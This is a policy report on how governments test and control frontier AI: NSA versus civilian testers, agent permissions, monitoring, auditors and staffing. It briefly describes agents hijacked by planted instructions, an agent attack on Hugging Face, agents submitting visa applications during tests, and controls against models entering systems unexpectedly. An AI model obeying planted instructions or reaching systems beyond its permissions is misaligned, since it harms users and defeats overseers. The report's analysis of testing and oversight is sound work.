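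Security experts use the test results to limit the AI agent's permissions. The agent might be allowed to open only the reports that the current user may read, and to draft orders but not send them. A person then approves each order, which helps only if that person reads it properly. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that users need training against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines.

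The official can now approve the system, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a trial with 50 users. Once it is running, staff watch for unusual requests and strange orders, and need a quick way to switch the agent off. They also need to know in advance which changes would require another approval.

ChatGPT Mil went through such a process. Military Times cited a former defence official as saying that security testing for GenAI.mil involves the NSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency. OpenAI said that the data stays isolated in the government's environment and that the company doesn't train its public or commercial models on it. Navy guidance bars staff from entering health records or information that identifies individuals. Military Times gives no test results, so readers can't tell how well the system resists hijacking.

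### When the model changes every few weeks

This process suits software that changes little over a year. When a company updates ordinary software, reviewers can see which lines of code changed and concentrate on those. A model update can change weights throughout the model, and nobody can reliably tell from the weights which behaviours will differ. An agent that resisted every planted instruction in May might obey one in June because the new version is better at following instructions.

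In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. His memo made this "a primary procurement criterion" (Forecast International, *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, 2026). The launch of ChatGPT Mil suggests that the deadline will be hard to meet. OpenAI had planned to bring it to GenAI.mil in July (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026), but it arrived on August 31, "after months of security testing" (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

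The number of reviews is as much of a problem as the length of each one. If a full review takes a team six weeks, the team can complete eight in a year. A platform with three suppliers that each release six versions a year needs 18 reviews, so its operator has to employ more than two teams, skip versions or test less thoroughly. Custom agents make this far worse. GenAI.mil supported more than 100,000 of them by July, and checking each for half an hour would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for about 28 people. Reviewing every agent is impractical, so the operator has to restrict what all of them can do by default.

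The Pentagon is trying to save time in several ways. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Hegseth's memo calls for rapid reciprocity, in which one office accepts another's approval. Edwards describes a pilot in which AI agents do part of the compliance paperwork. Mitchell (2026) reported in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that in October the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, a faster approval process for vendors' software, and planned to add frontier models to its security testing.

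Reciprocity works if the second office uses the system in the same way as the first. If the logistics office approved Heron to draft orders and another office lets it send them, the second office is relying on tests that didn't cover its main risk. Automated paperwork is safe enough when it describes tests somebody has run. An AI tester could also speed up those tests, but if a similar model wrote the software, the tester might miss the same flaws, so people should check at least a sample of its work.

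Making security depend as little as possible on the model also helps. If the network prevents the agent from sending orders or opening another unit's files, that protection stays in place when the model is updated. Specialists can then repeat only the tests that each change requires.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The weights | Leakage and hijacking tests, with some new attacks |
| A tool or data source | The boundary, the permissions and attacks through the new connection |
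| The filters or standing instructions | Safeguard tests, and ordinary tasks to see what the change blocks |
| The group of users | Access rights and monitoring capacity |

The office should keep the old version available for a while, because even a careful review will sometimes miss a fault that users find on the first day.

### Should the state build its own frontier model?

A government could go further and run a frontier AI project itself. The main argument for doing so is protection from spies. Intelligence agencies could check the project's staff against secret files and watch the foreign services that might recruit them, without waiting for a company to ask for help. The project would also have no paying customers waiting for the next release.

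But governments lose secrets too. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took a large number of classified files from the agency. A single state project would also be an obvious target for hostile intelligence services, and if it had combined the best methods of several companies, one theft could expose them all.

Whether theft would become more likely overall depends on what happens to the companies. If n companies each have a chance p of losing their weights in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

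1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is about 41%. A state project that replaced them all would lower the risk as long as its own chance of theft stayed below 41%, even if it attracted many more attacks. If the companies carried on alongside a state project with a 5% chance of theft, the total risk would rise to about 44%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the security argument for a state project gets much weaker unless the state also closes or takes over the private ones.

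A government takeover of AI companies would concentrate a great deal of power. Today, a president who wanted to use AI for unlawful surveillance would probably need a company's model, and the company might refuse. Anthropic has refused some uses and lost government business as a result. Staff on a government project could refuse too, but their superiors could replace them and classify the dispute.

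Supporters of a state project can reply that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. This is a good reply if legislators and courts can see what the project is doing, but secrecy makes that difficult. Outsiders such as Hugging Face and METR played an important part in uncovering the failures of July 2026. If agents in a classified project attacked another classified system, the public might never hear of it.

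As a compromise, companies could train their most dangerous models at sites similar to the high-security ones planned under NSPM-11. The government would guard the buildings and networks, the companies would keep control of the models, and outside testers with clearances could come in. This would provide much of the protection against spies and leave several organisations able to refuse an order. It would work less well after training, because a company serving millions of customers has to run copies of its model elsewhere.

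### Who tests a system that the government owns?

When CAISI or AISI tests a company's model, the tester and the owner are different organisations. For the government's own AI, under NSPM-11, the NSA's director helps write both the security baseline and the standard test methods while the agency is trying to acquire the best models. The memorandum doesn't mention the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

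The Biden-era memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced gave civilian testers more to do. RAND's *The White House's Big Vision of AI Safety* (2024) describes how the memorandum directed CAISI's forerunner to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. The memorandum also had that institute, the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats, with precautions so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. The risk of that mistake is greater when the state owns the model. If a government measures how well its own model can design a pathogen and then makes the model more capable, other governments could reasonably suspect a weapons programme.

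An agency that tests its own system also has reasons to be lenient. A bad result could delay a tool its commanders want, or embarrass the official who paid for it. Few outsiders have the clearance to test a secret system, so the testers will often have to come from inside the government. They can still be fairly independent if they belong to another agency, choose their own attacks, and can report to Congress without permission from the agency whose system they test.

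American law provides only part of this. Congress gets the Pentagon's report under section 1512, but the Pentagon carries out the review behind it. NSPM-11 prohibits unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for complying, but it names no outside body to check them and creates no right enforceable in court. The privacy group EPIC argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

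A government can be somewhat open even about its own weaknesses. AISI, for example, has described faults it found in its own research platform. An intelligence agency could rarely publish that much detail, but it could tell the congressional committees that oversee it how many of its AI systems it tested, how many failed and how long the repairs took.

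## Should an intelligence agency, a civilian body or outside auditors do the testing?

No single body should do all the testing. An intelligence agency such as the NSA knows the most about real attackers, a civilian body such as AISI can publish what it finds, and private auditors can work inside a company for months if the company lets them. In the United States, their roles have overlapped awkwardly since spring 2026, and the civilian body, CAISI, has lost the most influence.

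### Five questions for any tester

A government choosing a tester can ask:

- Does it know what real attackers can do, and will companies show it their systems?
- Can its staff test a frontier model well?
- Can it make a company hand over a model?
- Can outsiders read and check its results?
- Could a company or a politician influence its findings?

| Tester | Access to secrets | Technical depth | Power to compel | Openness | Independence |
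|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Good, with the NCSC's help | Strong | None | High | Needs companies' goodwill; part of a ministry |
| CAISI | Good, with other agencies' help | Strong but thinly staffed | None | High until June 2026, now very low | Needs companies' goodwill; increasingly close to the White House |
| NSA under the June order | The best on attackers | Strong in hacking | None under the order | Almost none | Wants to use the models it tests |
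| EU AI Office | Little intelligence of its own | Still growing | Strong | Low so far | Part of a political body |
| Private auditors | Whatever the client shows them | Varies | None | Depends on the contract | The client pays |

### Civilians who borrow secrets

AISI gets much of the benefit of an intelligence agency without being one. The NCSC, which reviewed the design of the Zero Energy range, is part of GCHQ, and GCHQ knows how foreign services attack. AISI then published the result along with the range's faults, including a misconfigured router, so readers could take them into account. If AISI had classified the report, ministers would have read the same headline, but no outsider could have questioned it.

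The separation is only partial. GCHQ also breaks into foreign systems, so it might have its own use for a flaw that AISI finds. AISI is part of a ministry, so ministers could tell it to stop publishing. And if a company refuses a request, as Anthropic did over Mythos 5.1, AISI can only ask again.

In November 2024, CAISI's forerunner set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to draw on expertise from across government. Members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and included the NSA, CISA and ten national laboratories. With this arrangement, CAISI's staff can run a model while a physicist from a nuclear laboratory judges whether its answer about a weapon is dangerous, without either having to learn the other's job.

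The weakness of this design is that borrowed experts still work for their own agencies. If the NSA can get models directly from companies, it has less reason to lend people to CAISI. Little is public about what TRAINS has tested, so outsiders can't tell how well the sharing worked.

### How the NSA moved ahead of CAISI

In early May 2026, CAISI still looked like the natural choice to run American testing. Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026) reported that CAISI had announced voluntary agreements with the three companies and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The new agreements also allowed tests in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that CAISI had far fewer staff and far less computing power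 than the big companies.

The June executive order then gave the NSA's director the decision on each model, but no power to demand that a model be handed over. A security memorandum issued the same week did not mention CAISI in its section on AI threats.

Both documents are public, but the next step is known mainly from unnamed people cited in a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They said that within about a week of the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The same sources said White House officials had already made CAISI take down its May announcement. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She said the whole administration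 was working closely together and praised Cairncross.

According to these sources, some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI kept testing internally. It also took part in the joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the halt can't have been complete. The instruction may have covered only American models, or someone may have allowed an exception.

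In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and by November CAISI was no longer publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The halt is therefore fairly well established, but accounts of who ordered it and why still rely on unnamed sources.

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". He said talks with developers were under way but would not confirm that any of them had given the NSA an unreleased model, or that the voluntary scheme was fully running. According to ExecutiveGov, access could mean using a company's online service, running a model on government machines or using it to test classified networks. ExecutiveGov described the aim as getting the best AI into the NSA faster, so the agency would be examining products it also wants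 to use.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Clayton has no background in the technology industry, but he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator.

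The force has until about the start of February 2027, 120 days in all, to make recommendations. At its first meeting it reportedly adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on the partisan site RedState, gives these details.

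Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force is considering whether to make companies report incidents. In one incident he cited, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. Mandatory reporting would give the government evidence that doesn't depend on which models a tester receives. But Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so if the task force recommends who should test AI, one of his own agencies will be a candidate. None of the task force's four leaders comes from CAISI.

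A week later, a White House official told The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the claim but could not reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. A senior Commerce official added that Secretary Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, the White House became involved at the department's invitation well before the June order, and this wasn't simply a takeover.

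In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials may have meant the same change. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, so it is unclear whether anyone has formally moved.

### The case for the NSA

The NSA monitors foreign hackers, so it can judge whether a model would give a particular adversary anything new. Suppose Heron, a hypothetical model, is unusually good at attacking one make of industrial controller. A civilian tester would record a high score. The NSA might know that a foreign service has been trying to break into that controller for two years without success, which would make the score much more alarming. Or it might know that the service got in last spring without AI, which would make the score less alarming.

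A secret benchmark keeps developers from training on the test. Secrecy also stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect, a benefit that Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, despite strongly criticizing the order. If a foreign service knew that the test covered 50 kinds of attack, it could concentrate on one that the test left out.

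The NSA can also hold an unreleased model on classified networks and assign cleared staff to work on it. AISI and the private firm Irregular both let test agents reach the real internet in 2026, so experience with isolated networks is useful.

These are good reasons to use the NSA's knowledge, but weaker reasons to put the agency in charge. The NSA could write secret tasks for CAISI to run in a classified environment, or brief CAISI's testers on what particular adversaries can do. TRAINS already existed for that kind of exchange.

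The tasks can also stay secret while the rest of the scheme is public. Exam boards keep next year's paper secret but publish the rules and old papers. The NSA could likewise publish retired tasks after checking that they don't reveal how it detects attacks.

So far the government has withheld far more than the tasks. In September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four agencies to obtain the framework, the terms for taking part and the names of participants. Allen announced the case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). A White House spokesperson defended withholding even the unclassified parts, saying that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

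The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a post on a small blog, describes the government's list of the records it found. The government withheld all 30, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page framework dated 31 July 2026. It cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws and privileged internal communications. A seven-page document probably doesn't contain many test tasks, so the need to protect the benchmark can't easily explain withholding all of it.

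### The case for a civilian body

When a civilian body publishes its methods, other people can find its mistakes. Critics could object to CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models because CAISI had explained how it ran each one. If the NSA set up a model badly and gave it too low a score, only the model's developer would have a chance of noticing, and only if the NSA showed it the details.

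Defenders also need the results, and they can't act on a classified score. A hospital's security chief who reads that a model took 15 hours to get through a network where nobody responded to alarms can put someone on duty over the weekend. Hickok expects that many security professionals at critical infrastructure companies will never learn what the tests found. She also doubts that foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them, and compares the order unfavourably with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where officials publish criteria that others can challenge.

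An intelligence agency can use a software flaw to spy, whereas a civilian body would only want it fixed. In 2017 hackers published EternalBlue, an attack on Windows that the NSA had reportedly kept for years. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. That May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

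The NSA does disclose some of the flaws it finds. In 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious fault in how Windows checked digital certificates. The NSA is also only one of several agencies that decide whether the US government discloses a flaw or keeps it secret.

Frontier models make this conflict of interest more serious. With a month's private access to Heron, the NSA could collect hundreds of flaws in widely used programs before any hospital or software company received the model. The NSA's director also runs Cyber Command, and Charles Moore, a former deputy head of that command, has called AI essential for offensive and defensive operations, according to The Decoder. Because the framework is secret, outsiders don't know whether it forbids the NSA to use a model to collect flaws during the test period.

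OpenAI has lobbied for CAISI. In June it published a policy blueprint calling for the centre to get more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued that CAISI could already do sophisticated testing and had working relationships with the leading developers. OpenAI has seen this testing first-hand, since CAISI found the chain of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. But OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that security officials might judge a model risky and slow its release, so a company could reasonably prefer a tester it already knows and that has no power to block a release.

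Others in Washington worry more about testing itself than about who does it. David Sacks, the investor who was Trump's first AI adviser, warned that an overzealous testing process could delay new models, whichever agency ran it.

Civilian testers are politically vulnerable too, as the halt to CAISI's reports showed. Supporters of bringing its staff closer to the White House told the Associated Press that this could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials would soften or withhold findings that the industry disliked. Both could happen. A law requiring CAISI to publish a summary of every evaluation within a fixed time, except for details that would help attackers, would let it gain influence while still informing the public.

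Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice raised a different objection, that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The order supports his point, since its benchmark covers only hacking. An NSA team could run that benchmark well and still have no reason to check whether an AI agent leaks its users' medical records.

### Should the NSA mark its own exam?

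The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and apply it leaves nobody outside the agency with the skill and access to catch a mistake.

Mingyan Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres to do the assessments. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are non-profit organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. They have cleared staff and secure buildings, and don't take money from the companies whose models they would test. Government agencies would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the scheme for vetting cloud services, already works this way, with outside assessors testing the services and officials granting approval.

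Suppose the NSA puts Heron just below the threshold and an assessor puts it well above. They would have to compare logs, and might discover that one of them had given the model too few tokens. Under the current arrangement, there is no second result to prompt that comparison.

The proposal adds time and expense, which the federation considers manageable because the centres already have contracts and facilities. A harder problem is that many of the centres depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of AI companies but not entirely of the agency whose work they check. Carnegie Mellon's institute also helped build Gold Eagle's reporting platform, so it has other business with the officials running the scheme. Letting CAISI assess some of the same models would be a useful extra check.

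The federation separately proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. This seems easy to accept, because criteria such as "can install a repair within ten days" reveal nothing useful to an attacker. A rural water utility could then see what it has to improve before applying.

### Brussels can insist

Unlike the British and American testers, the EU AI Office can compel a company to let it test a model. Since August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has let the office evaluate a model when a company's written answers aren't enough, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to run the tests. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access.

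This power would have helped AISI when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from it. But the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so the power is weakest in the weeks before release, when testing is most useful. The Commission's known steps so far are the letters it sent in August.

The EU also has no equivalent of the NSA, because its member states keep most of their intelligence to themselves. The AI Office would need their help to learn what foreign hackers can already do. The Office isn't free of politics either, because it is part of the Commission, which also handles the EU's trade with the United States, where most of these companies are based. The Commission may therefore find it hard to treat a large fine as a purely technical matter.

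To use its legal power well, the AI Office needs staff or contractors who know what to ask for. An official who demands "access to the model" may get the public version with every filter on, and a capability evaluation of that version could mostly measure refusals. The staff or contractors should know to ask for a version that doesn't refuse requests, and be able to notice if the company sent something else.

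### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House has also turned to private auditors. The one-page accord that Trump and six companies signed in September provides for "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Trump called these voluntary standards "morally binding".

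At the 3 December meeting, the companies agreed to hire auditors and set minimum standards, Reuters reported, citing a White House statement. By the end of the year, each company is also to form an internal team and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into systems unexpectedly. Each will aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

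The companies are to hire auditors by 31 December but do not need to have the minimum standards until the end of January, so the auditors may at first have no agreed standards to audit against. The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations are due within days of the January deadline, so Clayton's team will have almost no audit results to learn from.

There is still a decent case for auditors. They can look at how a company runs its training and tests, which an agency can't see if it receives only a finished model. METR spent six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face and learned things that no capability evaluation would have revealed. Private firms can also hire quickly and pay well, and they have no use for a secret stock of software flaws.

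But the companies choose and pay the outside auditors. The Associated Press pointed out that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and go without their evaluations. An auditor who delays a profitable release may lose the client to one who wouldn't. The government could reduce this pressure by collecting a fee from every signatory and assigning the auditors itself. It could also forbid companies to dismiss an auditor during an investigation, and require auditors to report serious findings directly to CAISI.

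### Who checks the auditors?

None of the deadlines from the December meeting is for deciding who qualifies as an auditor. A large accounting firm could confirm that a company has a policy on AI agents but might not be able to tell whether an agent would break it. Specialist firms make mistakes too. Irregular, which knows far more about testing AI than most firms that might apply, told models that they were offline when they weren't.

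AI audits also require skills that ordinary audits don't. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way, so an auditor who checks only the result would miss the mistake. There is no standard process yet for this kind of test.

Other fields have dealt with the problem by having a public body oversee the private firms that do the checking. After accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board, so Clayton should know the model well. In Britain, the NCSC's CHECK scheme approves the security firms that test public bodies' systems.

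CAISI or AISI could test AI auditors directly by planting weaknesses in a practice system, such as a gap in a filter or an agent with too many permissions, and seeing how many an auditor finds. The result also helps to estimate what the auditor missed. If an auditor finds m of k planted weaknesses and r real ones, the total number of real weaknesses is roughly

N ≈ r × k / m.

Suppose two auditors test different systems, each with 10 weaknesses planted to check the auditor's work, and each reports 12 real weaknesses. The first auditor found 8 of the planted ones, so that system probably has about 15 real weaknesses, of which the auditor missed three. The second found 3, which suggests about 40 real weaknesses, of which 28 were missed. A board that saw only the reports of real weaknesses would think the auditors equally good.

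The estimate assumes that the planted weaknesses are as hard to find as the real ones, and ten planted weaknesses are too few for a precise estimate. For 8 out of 10, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%, so even the better auditor could have missed as few as one real weakness or as many as a dozen. Planting more would narrow the range, but people who know how attackers think have to invent each one.

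This work would also answer a question from Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn, who asked the Associated Press what role is left for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. A small civilian team can't test every model, but it could examine a dozen auditing firms each year and publish their scores.

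## Can governments hire and keep these experts?

Britain has shown that a government can hire security experts for AI if it pays well above its normal rates. By mid-2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff. Little is public about how long these experts stay, so it is harder to judge whether a government can keep them. CAISI had about an eighth of AISI's budget, lost two directors between April and July, and by the end of September was not recruiting for any of its teams.

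### The jobs on offer

The AI Security Institute's April 2026 advert, *Cyber Security Researcher, AISI*, is for a job building cyber ranges. The researcher designs simulated networks and capture-the-flag tasks, gives AI models suitable hacking tools, works out how to score their attempts and explains the results to non-technical officials. Applicants need strong Python, practical experience in at least one area of security, and experience building or running test environments. They must also have a strong interest in AI safety, but experience in it is an advantage, not a requirement.

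These jobs can require fairly little experience. Built In's *Cybersecurity Engineer*, which appears to advertise a similar post at AISI, includes among its examples of suitable candidates a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) with at least a year's experience, and someone who builds exercises for a security training company.

NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes CAISI's teams instead of individual posts. A red-teamer on the Agent Security team attacks AI agents by hand and with automated tools, and helps write guidance on building them securely. The Partnerships team, whose work is closest to a policy adviser's, manages agreements with AI companies, drafts guidelines and develops voluntary standards. CAISI employs only US citizens, who work in person in Washington or San Francisco.

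Other parts of the US government employ test and evaluation scientists. In August, Effective Altruism's job site, the *Opportunities Board*, listed what appears to be a federal post at Fort Belvoir, an army base in Virginia. According to the site's AI-generated summary, the scientist would plan and run tests of AI for national security, including tests for bias and robustness.

| Job | Main work | Advertised pay | In dollars, roughly |
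|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber researcher, AISI | Building ranges and hacking tasks | £85,000–£135,000 | $115,000–$180,000 |
| Cyber specialist at any level, AISI | Testing models before and after release | £65,000–£145,000 | $85,000–$195,000 |
| Offensive security post, Alan Turing Institute | Research for a government AI security programme | £45,505–£51,465 | $60,000–$70,000 |
| Test and evaluation scientist, Fort Belvoir | Testing AI for national security | $121,785–$158,322 | $121,785–$158,322 |
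| Red-teamer, CAISI | Attacking AI agents | Not stated | Not stated |

A testing body also needs someone to protect its own systems, as METR learned from its two incidents. 80,000 Hours lists infrastructure security among the areas where the shortage is worst.

### Can a foreigner get clearance in time?

The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page says the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. But the April advert ruled out sponsorship and was open mainly to British, Irish, Commonwealth and some European nationals. Policy staff must always meet the civil service's nationality rules.

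Vetting may be the bigger obstacle. Britain's two lower national security clearances usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. AISI asked applicants for one cyber post to stay for at least 24 months, according to Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*. An expert who moved to London from abroad for that job might not qualify for even the lower clearances until those 24 months were up. Many posts don't need clearance, but AISI can't easily use an uncleared expert for work that depends on secrets from GCHQ.

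American intelligence agencies take even longer to bring people in. Horizon reports that the NSA generally requires a full clearance, often with a polygraph test, and that the process can take a year or more. An expert who applied when Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026 might not start until April 2027, by which time the model would be out of date. CAISI and parts of the Energy Department and the Treasury do some unclassified work, so new hires there can start sooner.

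### Paying above the scale

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets around the civil service's pay limits by adding a "technical allowance" to the base salary. Its *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, an advert still open in November, sets a base of £48,540 and an allowance of at least £36,460 at level 4, for a total of at least £85,000. At the top level, the base is £76,475 and the allowance is £68,525.

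The allowance makes a large difference to pay. The Alan Turing Institute advertised a post in its Offensive Security Unit, part of the government's AI security research programme, at no more than £51,465. Even AISI's lowest technical level pays £13,500 more.

The adverts are less clear about pensions. In April AISI advertised an employer contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, which is 28.97% of the full salary. Its careers page applies the same percentage only to base salary, which would make the contribution about £12,300. An applicant would need to ask which is right, since the two figures differ by more than £12,000 a year.

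AI companies still pay far more than governments. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express, reports that AISI staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. The gap is probably smaller for most security specialists, since a penetration tester with a year's experience is unlikely to have been offered millions. But 80,000 Hours found that even non-profits and small companies can match ordinary security salaries, while government pays less.

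AISI offers other attractions, such as access to unreleased models and freedom from commercial deadlines. Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. He argued in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination on AI was important and short of resources. Such motives can attract people but may not keep someone who has a mortgage and a standing offer from a company.

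### Who has the staff?

The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists its funding as £66 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of that.

Neither that report nor CAISI's careers page gives a headcount, but the budget sets a rough limit. Based on the Fort Belvoir salaries, a reasonable guess is that each employee costs $200,000 a year, including benefits and office space. At that rate, $10 million pays for at most 50 people and leaves nothing for computing. Guest researchers and staff on loan from other agencies would add to that number.

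CISA is much larger, but by June it had lost about a third of its staff within a year and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon. The executive order gave it new work that same month. When the European Commission set up the EU AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so the figure isn't comparable with AISI's count of technical staff.

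In October, the British government announced an extra £120 million for AISI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists new bodies in the same budget, including a £40 million unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control and a £70 million centre at the NCSC to track weaknesses in the country's networks. These bodies will all want the same kind of people as AISI, so parts of the government may end up competing with each other for staff.

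AISI's workload is also growing. In 10 Downing Street's 1 December statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and promised that it would publish details of new international standards.

How many people AISI has to hire depends heavily on how long they stay. A body of N people who stay T years on average must replace about

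N / T people a year.

If AISI had 100 staff who each stayed two years, it would need to replace 50 a year. If they stayed four years, it would need to replace 25. Doubling to 200 staff over two years, with people staying for two, would take roughly 125 recruits a year, 75 to replace people who leave and 50 to expand. A bonus for staying a third year could therefore do more for staffing than another round of recruitment.

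### CAISI's directors

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. He was out within days (four, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*), and accounts of the reason differ. The White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. A Commerce official told The Daily Signal, for *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), only that the department had "decided to move in a different direction". Burns was reportedly still being onboarded at the time.

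The official account doesn't rule out the Post's, since a department can change direction because of someone's former employer. The Post's account is also plausible because the Pentagon was in an open dispute with Anthropic that spring.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios on 20 July (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became CAISI's acting director, and in November CAISI still had no permanent leader.

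AISI's leaders have changed as well. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director, replacing Oliver Ilott, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the institute's directors by 30 November 2026, when they wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Irving has left his post as chief scientist. Jade Leung gave up her full-time job as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

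Britain has not found a way to keep senior people in place either. But AISI kept publishing major tests throughout these changes, while CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November. An expert choosing between the two would probably worry more about CAISI's halt in publishing than about the salary.

### Ways into government

| Route | What it does well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
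| Permanent post | Builds up experience that stays in the organisation | Slow to fill, especially with clearance |
| Special pay scale | Narrows the gap with companies | Can't match the highest offers |
| Loan from another public body | Brings people who already know government, and perhaps have clearance | The lending body loses an expert |
| Fellowship | Quick, and someone else does the searching | Fellows may leave once they know the job |
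| US Tech Force | Can recruit on a large scale | Tours are temporary, and AI security is only part of the work |
| Reserve of outside experts | Provides rare skills in an emergency | Members have other jobs and may work for affected companies |
| National laboratory | Has scientists, computers and classified buildings | Works for many clients with their own priorities |
| Contractor | Available quickly for a specific task | The knowledge leaves with the contractor |

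The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring, launched the US Tech Force in 2025 to place technologists in agencies for limited periods. The programme was seeking about 1,000 people in June 2026, when the executive order directed the office to use it for more cybersecurity hiring. That target covers all kinds of technology work, and Horizon did not report how many people had started or how many of them knew about AI security.

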